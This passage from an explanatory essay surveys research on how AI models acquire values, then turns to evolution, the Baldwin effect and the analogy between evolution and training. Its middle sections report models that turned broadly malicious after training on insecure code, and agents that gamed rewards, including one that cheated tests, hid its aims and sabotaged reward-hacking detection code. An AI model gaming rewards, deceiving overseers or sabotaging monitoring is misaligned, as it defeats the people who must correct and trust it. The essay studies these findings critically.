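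Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers compared different numbers of lives saved in different countries and estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference that no developer is likely to have wanted.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised this kind of measurement in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that small changes in the format of a question could greatly change a model's apparent values. GPT-4o mostly gave neutral answers to questions about lives in different countries when they allowed it to. Forcing a choice may therefore make a very slight tendency look like a strong preference.

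Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies here. The formula assumes that models are noisily rational, so it can't test whether they are. A model might also choose consistently because it has learned how people or fictional AIs tend to answer. The study is good evidence that choices become more coherent with scale, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do when its choices have consequences.

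### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change a model's apparent values in ways its trainers did not intend. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

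Another model was trained on the same flawed code, but with requests explaining that the code was for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the change. A likely explanation is that secretly giving someone unsafe code suggests a malicious author, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

Other researchers soon found similar effects. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced them by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, including models with as few as half a billion connection strengths. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less so. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore normal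 behaviour. In January 2026, *Nature* published an extended version of the original study, in which some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also investigated why the effect spreads. To train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned a general tendency to give harmful answers, which fitted the data more efficiently. The medical examples are consistent with both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful", and the network's inductive bias favours the second.

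The questions in these experiments were often artificial, and even the affected models usually gave normal answers. But the results are strong evidence that what a model learns from an example doesn't depend only on what its trainers meant to teach.

### Anthropic's constitution

Examples can teach the wrong lesson, so a developer could also explain the intended one. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document that describes the character and values it wants them to have. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create biological weapons, but it mostly explains reasons and relies on the model's judgement. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude models use it to write practice conversations and rank possible answers.

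One reason the constitution gives for preferring judgement to rules fits the research on emergent misalignment. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn the more general lesson that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people.

Anthropic also considered training Claude only to obey some outside source, without values of its own. It decided against this partly because a model that stopped obeying in some situation would have no other ethical basis for its behaviour. Anthropic still asks Claude to prioritize supporting human oversight over acting on its other ethical views, since training may fail to give it good ones.

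The constitution is an attempt to specify values, but it also relies on learning. A programmer could not write a usable definition of "honest" or "caring" in a few pages of code. The constitution can use these words because the model has already learned from human text what people mean by them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the normative assumptions come partly from the document and partly from human writing.

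The document describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, but only tests of Claude's behaviour can show how far the model has acquired them. A model could learn to describe these values accurately without acting on them under pressure. Anthropic warns that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character may not fit the document.

### Reward hacking and values nobody chose

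Specified objectives carry their own risk, *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI trained the agent by rewarding it for its score instead of for finishing the race. The agent found a place where it could drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and never finished, but on average scored about 20% higher than human players.

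OpenAI could have added a penalty for going in circles, but the agent might then have found another trick. A designer can't list every trick in advance, for much the same reason that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver. More capable agents are better at finding tricks. A weak agent might never have found this one, so its designers might have thought the reward was fine. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI systems become more powerful and autonomous.

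Learned values avoid some of this, because they can cover situations that nobody thought to write down. But they may be values that nobody chose, and they can be harder to check. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing. If a model learns to value some lives more than others, people may not notice until they ask the right question, and the answer may depend on how they word it. A written constitution helps by giving people something to compare the model's behaviour with.

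One of these failures can also cause the other. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. One trick was to end a program early so that the tests appeared to pass.

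After the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to hide its aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks with software tools.

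The most effective remedies included preventing the cheating and changing what the model was told about it. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with the flawed code for a security class, the same actions affected the model's values differently when they no longer implied bad intentions.

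## What evolution shows about the origin of intelligence

Training can leave a model with values that nobody chose, but people still set up the training. Nobody set up the process that produced human beings. Many people take this as the best evidence that general intelligence can emerge in a machine:

1. Natural selection produced general intelligence without a designer.
2. A computer can run a comparable search.
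3. So general intelligence can emerge in a computer too.

If both premises are true, position (d) is false, because a search on a computer is an algorithm. But the argument supports only the claim that intelligence can emerge, not that it must. At one time, everything that flew under its own power had evolved, but people later designed aeroplanes.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this comparison in 1976 to argue that engineers would succeed. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish this kind of argument from the one above. On Moravec's kind of argument, if a blind process could find general intelligence, the problem may be easy enough for engineers to solve by another method, such as deliberate design.

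### Would we notice if intelligence were rare?

Both arguments assume that human intelligence did not take an extraordinary amount of luck. Shulman and Bostrom object that our existence can't establish this. Anyone intelligent enough to ask the question would live on a planet where intelligence had evolved, whether that happens on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If Earth was that lucky, a computer that reran its history would almost certainly produce no general intelligence.

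The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room. How likely should each person think it is that the coin landed heads, before looking at her number?

According to the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. Heads and tails are then equally likely, because everyone in either group wakes in a room. If she learns she is in room 7, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because her chance of being in that room is one in ten after heads and one in a thousand after tails.

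Under the *self-indication assumption*, she should also favour possibilities with more people in them, so before looking she should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing the number 7 then makes the two equally likely.

The self-indication assumption almost eliminates the objection, because it favors universes with more observers, and a universe where intelligence evolves easily has far more of them. But it does so with hardly any biological evidence, and it has other odd results, such as requiring anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption, the objection stands, and only further evidence can weaken it.

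### Octopuses, crows and elephants

That evidence has to come from traits that our own existence doesn't guarantee. Echolocation is an example, since humans could have evolved without bats. If echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with intelligent observers, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of 100% over 1% by a hundred. Intelligence in animals outside the human lineage is the same kind of evidence.

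The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless use tools and communicate by sight. The human and crow lines separated about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have some sense of number.

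In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared brain development in chickens, geckos and mice. They found that birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they sense, but build them from neurons that form in different places and at different times. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately. The same year, Nikolai Hecker and colleagues found that some bird and mammal neurons have similar genetic switches, which suggests that both groups built on features inherited from a common ancestor.

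These cases are good evidence that evolution can turn a simple nervous system into a fairly clever brain without extraordinary luck. They don't show that the rest of the way to human intelligence is easy. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible readings:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such a beginning.
- There is a very hard step between a crow's intelligence and a human's.
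- The common ancestor's nervous system was, by luck, unusually easy to build on.

The first species to reach human-level intelligence could prevent others from following, for example by driving its closest competitors extinct. So the fact that no other living species has reached it does not necessarily favour a hard step.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. Among the rare planets where all of them happened in time, the share that finished as early as Earth did would be about

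(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

If human evolution required one hard step, the chance that it would produce humans as early as it did, given that it did so while Earth was habitable, is 80%. With seven hard steps the chance is about 22%, and with a hundred it is about one in three billion, so human evolution probably didn't involve hundreds of hard steps. But the calculation doesn't include how hard each step is. Observers exist only on planets where the steps happened early, so they would see the same timing whether a step normally takes ten billion years or a trillion.

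The same model implies that probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This is some reason to think a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities would be most of the way to general intelligence, though a single step could still be very hard.

### The computation that evolution used

The second premise, that a computer can run a comparable search, requires enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much from the number of neurons in living animals. They assumed about 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at a time. They concluded that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. The lower figure looks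 like a slip, because the numbers they list multiply out to at least 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, made a better-known estimate in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She assumed that the average animal in our evolutionary past did about as much computation as a nematode worm, which gave a total of about 10⁴¹ operations. She treated this as close to an upper limit on the computation that training a transformative model could require, and gave more weight to lower estimates.

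For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. This was among the largest training runs with a published estimate at the time. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. If training runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, as they did in the early 2020s, they would reach it in 20 to 24 years, though growth might slow long before then.

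An engineer could avoid much of this work. A great deal of natural selection acted on immune systems, digestion and other things that a computer doesn't need, and the same fatal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation required by many orders of magnitude, but they can't tell whether by 5, 10 or 25. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which evolution didn't have to simulate. An engineer could use real robots instead, but they would have to operate in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

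Rerunning evolution in full is therefore far beyond current computers, and it is unclear whether a more efficient version would be too. Language models acquired wide-ranging abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's estimate. They had two advantages over natural selection: a training method that calculates which way to change each connection, and a vast amount of text written by people whose brains had already evolved. Their success is evidence that not every general learner has to repeat evolution's work, but it is not evidence that a learner could do without the results of that work.

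### What fits in a genome

Evolution also had to fit its results into the human genome, which holds only about 775 megabytes. Zador calculated that this is far too little to list the brain's connections.

The larger a brain is, the more information it takes to specify its wiring. Suppose an animal has 1,000 neurons with 100 connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 10 bits, so specifying all of them takes about a million bits, or an eighth of a megabyte. A genome can easily hold that much, but for larger brains it has to contain rules instead, such as one that makes every neuron of a certain type connect to its neighbours.

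Zador concludes that these rules give animals strong innate biases about what to learn and how to behave. He points out that a young horse can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. They have had too little experience to have learned these skills. In his view, most of an animal's behaviour comes from its inherited wiring, and learning within its lifetime plays a smaller part than AI researchers often assume.

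*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of space. It argues that people learn all their significant mental skills, and that the genome supplies only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small set of simple circuits. The essay contrasts this with the theory of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who see the mind as a collection of evolved programs for particular problems, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators.

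The essay's best evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted signals from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual region do, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people have also learned to find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process partly in brain regions normally used for sight.

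These results show that much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can do more than one job, but not that it starts out blank. The rerouted region processed vision less well than a normal visual region, perhaps because of the surgery or perhaps because the normal one has useful wiring from the start. Zador's examples are mostly skills that animals need from birth, while the essay is mainly about skills that people acquire over years. Both could be right about their own examples, since people have to learn to read but foals can walk without being taught.

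The small size of the genome matters more to the dispute about design than how these two views divide up its contents. The human genome takes up less storage than many video games, even though it includes instructions for the rest of the body as well as the brain. This supports position (b), because it suggests that the starting point for a general learner can be short enough for people to write down. But a short program can still be extremely hard to find. The genome also needs the cell's machinery to read it, so a fair count would include some of that machinery.

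### How learning can guide evolution

If genes supply only part of a skill and learning supplies the rest, evolution and learning can help each other. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning could change the course of evolution even though children don't inherit what their parents have learned. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*.

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) tests the idea in its title on a deliberately difficult case. Each simulated animal has 20 possible connections in its brain and one gene for each. The brain is useful only if all 20 connections are right. Having 19 right is no better than having none, so evolution has no partial successes to build on. If genes can only be right or wrong, a random animal has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of having the useful brain.

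Hinton and Nowlan then allowed a third kind of gene, written "?", which leaves a connection to learning. The animal sets all its "?" connections at random, tries the result, and repeats this until it finds the useful brain or dies. If its other genes are all right, its chances depend on how many connections it has to learn:

| Connections left to learning | Chance of success per try | Chance of success within 1,000 tries |
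|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | Nearly 100% |

An animal with more right genes therefore tends to succeed sooner. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) summarises the simulation, in which 1,000 animals had 1,000 tries each and those that succeeded earlier were more likely to become parents. At the start, half of the genes were "?", a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong, so only about three animals in a thousand would have had no wrong genes. After about 20 generations, the wrong genes had disappeared. Without learning, evolution never solved the problem.

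The animals' offspring inherited only genes, not what their parents had learned, but learning affected which animals became parents. About 45% of the genes stayed as "?", which left those connections to be learned, because an animal with only a few connections left to learn finds them so quickly that being born with them would be little advantage.

In the simulation, learning reduced the number of animals that evolution needed, but not the number of tries. Twenty generations of 1,000 animals is 20,000 animals, far fewer than the million or so that a random search would need, but together they could make up to 20 million tries. This is still an advantage if a try takes far fewer resources than raising a new animal, as it usually does. The simulation also relies on animals recognising the useful brain when they find it, so a standard of success has to exist before the learning starts.

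Houghton found that cooperation can have a similar effect. In his version, the animals don't learn, but they form groups of four, and a group succeeds if at least one member has the right gene for each of the 20 properties. The average number of right genes rose quickly from 6 to 16, then slowly, because a group whose members each have 16 right genes already succeeds about 97% of the time.

Hinton and Nowlan admit that their problem is extreme. If most real problems allow partial success, evolution can solve them with less help from learning.

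### Complex functions and useful steps

An experiment with self-copying computer programs shows how much partial successes matter. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could only copy itself. Copying errors sometimes changed, added or removed instructions. Programs competed for space, and those that performed certain logical functions received extra energy, so they ran faster and made more copies.

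The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. For example, comparing 1100 with 1010 gives 1001. The programs had only one logical instruction, and they had to use it at least five times to perform EQU. The researchers rewarded harder functions more. The two simplest each doubled a program's energy, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
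|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

EQU never evolved without rewards for simpler functions, even though the populations in the last row tried more different programs on average. But no particular simpler function was necessary. The researchers tested all 36 ways of removing the rewards for one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. The gap between 46% and 34% is small enough that it may be due to chance.

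In one population that the researchers studied closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps of mutation and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The step just before EQU was harmful. It destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but reversing that mutation also removed EQU. So evolution doesn't always raise fitness at every step. This lineage needed luck to survive the harmful step, since only two programs ever had that version.

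This is strong evidence that selection can build a complicated function without anyone writing it, and that the environment has to reward steps along the way. The researchers chose those rewards, however. To the objection that this rigged the result, they reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good enough defense for a test of Darwin's theory, but someone who wanted to evolve general intelligence would still have to find an environment with suitable steps. The researchers also wrote their own program for EQU, using only 19 instructions, so for this function, at least, design was possible and probably much quicker.

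### Bodies that make learning easier

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, combined evolution with learning in simulated animals. While DiscoRL searched for a better learning rule, their system kept the learning rule fixed and searched for better bodies. Each run worked as follows:

1. It started with 576 random bodies, each with a head and up to ten limbs.
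2. Each animal learned to control its body by reinforcement learning, with 5 million steps of practice.
3. The system picked four animals at random, chose the one that had earned the most reward, and made a copy with a changed body.
4. The copy learned to move from scratch, joined the population and replaced the oldest member.

A run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations. Some populations evolved on flat ground and others on ground with hills, steps and rubble. A third group had to push a box to a target across the rough ground.

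The researchers took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight. With a fifth of the practice, they did better on all eight. So a harder environment produced bodies better suited to learning other tasks, including ones that involved no pushing.

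The animals also showed a Baldwin effect. Within ten generations, the time they needed to reach a given level of skill had halved, even though the system selected them for how well they moved at the end of training, not for how fast they learned. Later bodies were more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control, though the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

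*The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* reports a similar saving. Robots that both evolved and learned took 8 generations to reach speeds that took 21 generations with evolution alone. They needed many more tests in total, but testing a new way of moving takes far fewer resources than building a new robot, just as a learning trial in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation stands for something that takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism.

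These results concern walking and pushing, so they are only weak evidence about general intelligence. With only three environments, it is hard to tell whether difficulty itself or a particular feature, such as the need for stable legs, made the difference. The experiment also involved considerable design, since people wrote the learning rule, the rewards and the ways a body could change.

### Foresight or cultivation

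A designer may be able to produce minds that evolution could not. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues that natural selection has no foresight, so a new part can spread only if it is useful straight away. Suppose an eye needs five separate genes and each is present in 20% of a population. Only one animal in 3,125 would have a complete eye, which is too few for the eye's usefulness to make any of the genes spread. Each gene would first have to become common for some other reason. A designer can plan all five parts and add them at the same time.

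Yudkowsky concludes that AI need not follow the path of human evolution. Our ancestors had very complicated brains long before they had general intelligence, but designers could start with a crude general mind whose parts already work together, then improve it, perhaps with its help.

The experiment with EQU supports Yudkowsky's premise, since evolution failed in all 50 populations when only the finished function was useful. But foresight helps only if the designer knows which parts a mind needs and how they fit together. We already know what an eye's lens is for, but the builders of OpenCog are still trying to get their components to help one another. Yudkowsky also thought that the search for a single simple principle was central to AI's earlier failures. The later success of language models counts against that diagnosis, because they use one fairly uniform kind of network trained with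 one main method, although they also rely on harnesses with several parts.

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* proposes giving up this kind of planning. In its artificial ecology, small programs vary at random and compete for a limited supply of computational energy. Programs survive if they process information efficiently, and no human rates their answers. The researcher chooses the environment and the starting programs but doesn't design the programs that evolve from them.

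The proposal predicts that several features of human thought will appear without anyone specifying them:

- a fast, automatic way of thinking alongside a slow, deliberate one;
- specialised regions like those of the cortex;
- reasoning by analogy;
- motivation that comes from within the system.

These are untested predictions of a theoretical framework, and its supporting evidence comes from systems far simpler than anything that can reason by analogy. Digital organisms in Tierra and in Avida, the program Lenski and colleagues used, have evolved parasitism and cooperation that nobody programmed. In *novelty search*, a method Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011, a program keeps whatever behaves differently from before, whether or not it seems closer to the goal. Novelty search solved some mazes that a search aimed directly at the exit did not.

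The proposal also claims that its programs could not game human intentions, because there is no human reward to game. They could still exploit mistakes in the rules for energy, as simulated robots have done before. The proposal acknowledges that these rules are a designed standard for selection. But without human intentions, nothing pushes the ecology towards general intelligence unless intelligence happens to give programs a selective advantage.

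### Does general intelligence pay?

The advantage of general intelligence may not last. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that it has not yet been shown to help a species survive on evolutionary timescales. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years with little change in form, and cyanobacteria roughly three billion. Klotz adds that mass extinctions have not favoured clever species, and that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the entire species using it, such as nuclear weapons.

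The comparison of ages is somewhat unfair, because it compares a single species with whole groups of species. Mammals as a group have lasted for around 200 million years, and no individual species of horseshoe crab has lasted for 450 million. How long a species lasts also doesn't measure what it can do. Klotz acknowledges that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild than other birds, perhaps because they cope better with unfamiliar problems.

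Still, Klotz is right that success in evolution doesn't require general intelligence, and that intelligence requires a lot of resources. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Shulman and Bostrom add that cleverer animals may take longer to mature, and that learning is less useful where most animals die young. An artificial ecology could therefore run for a very long time and fill up with the equivalent of bacteria. To avoid this, its makers would have to choose conditions where thinking uses few enough resources, lives are long enough and problems are varied enough for intelligence to be a net advantage.

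## What evolution shows about the origin of values

Bacteria survive without general intelligence, but no organism could survive for long if it treated food and poison alike. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces human values, which he defines as systematic preferences, back to simple distinctions like this one. On his account, organisms got their values from a history of selection that AI systems don't share.

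### From cell membranes to social norms

Heylighen starts from autopoiesis, the constant self-production that keeps organisms alive. An animal's body needs a steady supply of resources to keep rebuilding itself, so a thirsty animal looks for water, while a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself. Some conditions help this process and others threaten it, and Heylighen sees this as the origin of good and bad.

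Natural selection eliminates organisms after they have made a fatal mistake. An organism does better if an internal mechanism rejects the mistake before it proves fatal. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection. Heylighen gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry.

Suppose the berries on a bush are bitter and poisonous. Animals that swallow them die. Animals that happen to dislike bitterness spit them out, survive and pass the dislike on to their offspring, so after enough generations nearly every animal has it. An animal can now reject the berries without knowing anything about poison or survival. However, the dislike doesn't protect it from poisonous fruit that is sweet. If animals eat such fruit often enough to affect their survival, selection favours those with a further check, such as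 a sense of smell that detects the poison.

Over time, these checks form layers:

- A cell's membrane lets in useful molecules and keeps out toxic ones.
- Taste and pain make an animal stop something it has already started.
- Sight and memory let it avoid harm altogether, for example by walking around a thorn bush.
- Social norms can protect people from dangers they have never met, as when parents forbid a child to eat from the bush.

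Later layers are usually more abstract and look further ahead, but the older ones keep working. Heylighen emphasises that the layers never add up to a single score. For example, a hungry person eats freely, and only remembers that she wants to lose weight once she is less hungry.

People can also imagine several futures, find some more attractive than others, and choose one as a goal. A woman who plants an apple tree won't taste the fruit for years, but her liking for sweet things may have helped her choose that goal. On this account, people don't choose the values they use to pick their goals.

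The lower layers of this account are well supported, since even bacteria swim towards food and away from poison. The top layer is much less closely tied to survival. People learn norms from one another, and these norms have not each undergone natural selection. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy, for example, has no children. Values that began as stand-ins for survival can therefore lead to behaviour that selection would not have favoured.

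### Evolving the signal that agents learn from

If Heylighen is right, evolution can supply a standard of good and bad, and agents can learn how to meet it. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) had already tested this idea on a computer, to see whether agents could learn if natural selection was the only feedback.

Their agents lived in a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks:

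- The *action network* chose where to move. An agent inherited its starting connections, and learning then changed them.
- The *evaluation network* rated the agent's current situation. An agent inherited this network too, but nothing changed it during the agent's life.

The learning signal was the change in the rating from one step to the next. If an agent moved towards a plant and its rating rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent became more likely to repeat that move. No programmer decided that plants were good. An agent whose evaluation network rated carnivores highly would learn to approach them, and would probably die before it could pass that network on.

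Ackley and Littman found that populations survived to the end of the simulation more often with both learning and evolution than with either alone. But they reported no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the experiment in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials of each version. A trial ended when every agent was dead, or after 2,000 steps.

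| How the agents worked | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

The combination of evolution and learning again did best, but its lead over learning alone was only about 6%. With so many trials, that lead is very unlikely to be luck. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps allowed too few generations for selection to have much effect.

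Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced each neural network with a short, ordered list of adjustable rules. These populations lasted 1,277.1 steps on average with both learning and evolution, and 1,149.1 with learning alone, which was still longer than populations with neural networks lasted with both. So evolution can shape a useful learning signal, but in this test the structure that people gave the agents made a bigger difference.

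### When the best reward isn't the goal

A designer who wants an agent to find food might reward it for eating. In 2010, Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote "Reward Is Enough", worked with Lewis and other colleagues to test whether that is the best choice. Their paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished *fitness*, a measure of how well an agent's life had gone, from reward, the signal it learned from. Designers often treat the two as one. The team then searched for the reward that led to the highest fitness.

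In the first experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes, whose positions varied between lives. A closed box contained food, but once the agent opened the box, the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and contained food for the remaining 10,000.

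The researchers tried 54,000 rewards. As expected, the best one for this version gave a high value, between 0.3 and 0.5, to having just eaten. But it also penalized opening a box while hungry less than other hungry moments (−0.01 compared with −0.05). Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes, so when the food arrived they had already learned where to go and what to do. Some other rewards made agents keep the boxes open even more, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

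The second experiment gave a more dramatic result. A worm lay at the end of one of three short corridors, and the agent could detect it only by standing on it. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The possible rewards had this form:

reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

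Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second part rewards novelty, since it is zero when the agent repeats an action after one step and 0.9 × b when it does so after ten.

| Reward | a | b | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

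The agent with the best reward function gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating, and it ate over 370 times as many worms as the agent rewarded only for eating. The second agent planned as if its current observation contained everything it needed to know, so it expected worms to reappear where it had found them before and got stuck. The first agent planned the same way, but its reward for novelty kept it moving between corridors.

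Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity and play can evolve because they make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor view of its surroundings. An agent without such limitations would need only the reward for eating. This is a good explanation of why a learner's values might differ from the standard that selected them, but it doesn't show that the values have to evolve. The researchers included a reward for novelty because they guessed it would help, and they found the best reward values by testing them systematically. A designer who knows those values can now write them directly into an agent.

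### What evolution selected for and what people want

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but hardly anyone makes copying their genes a goal. People want food, sex, friendship, respect and interesting work. Many use contraception, and few donate sperm or eggs to have as many descendants as possible.

Some researchers take this as a warning about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, make the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

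1. Selection judged our ancestors only by how well they reproduced.
2. It produced people who mostly want other things.
3. So selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a mind that wants that result.
4. Training an AI system also selects for results, so the system may come to want something other than what its trainers rewarded.

Our ancestors did not know about genes, so they could hardly have wanted to spread them. Singh and colleagues quote an analysis by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants by making that her direct goal. Someone without that understanding, they say, does better if she values intermediate steps such as eating and having sex.

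Those steps served reproduction only in certain conditions. Sweetness was a good sign of energy when the sweetest available food was fruit, but it is an unreliable one in a shop full of sweeteners. A simulation shows how easily wants can stop serving reproduction. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes agents that decided for themselves when to mate and were rewarded for gaining energy. As they learned, they chose to mate less. Making mating rewarding in itself solved the problem.

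Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the comparison between evolution and training in two essays from 2022 and 2023. Today's AI systems learn mainly by *gradient descent*, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a network to improve its results. Pope argued that this resembles learning within a person's lifetime much more than it resembles evolution. Gradient descent changes the network directly and repeatedly, whereas selection acts about once a generation and can change a brain only indirectly, by changing the genome that helps to build it.

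He also argued that each person's brain learns from scratch in the world she grows up in, so modern people are not ancient minds whose values went wrong in a new environment. If she likes ice cream, it is because eating it was rewarding, not because a desire for descendants turned into a desire for ice cream. The lesson for AI developers would be to avoid rewarding what they don't want.

Training differs from evolution in important ways. Developers can inspect a system halfway through training and change its examples, which nobody could do for our ancestors. A language model also has concepts such as honesty before its trainers start rewarding honest answers, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a desire.

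But a weaker form of the warning still holds, because it also applies to learning within a lifetime. People learn to love their friends and their work through the brain's reward signals, yet many would refuse a machine that stimulated those signals directly and took everything else away. They have learned to want the things that were rewarding, not the reward itself. Gradient descent has a similar limitation. If two motives lead to the same behaviour during training, they earn the same reward, so the rewards don't determine which one the system learns.

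Pope could accept this and still be optimistic, since most children grow up with recognisably human values. The disagreement is then about how predictable the results of training are. Evolution is poor evidence on that, because it is a single case and a very different process. Trained systems are better evidence. The boat that drove in circles for points and the models that became broadly malicious after learning to write unsafe code both show that gradient descent can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, but not how often this will happen when developers are looking for it.

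### Do language models have values of their own?

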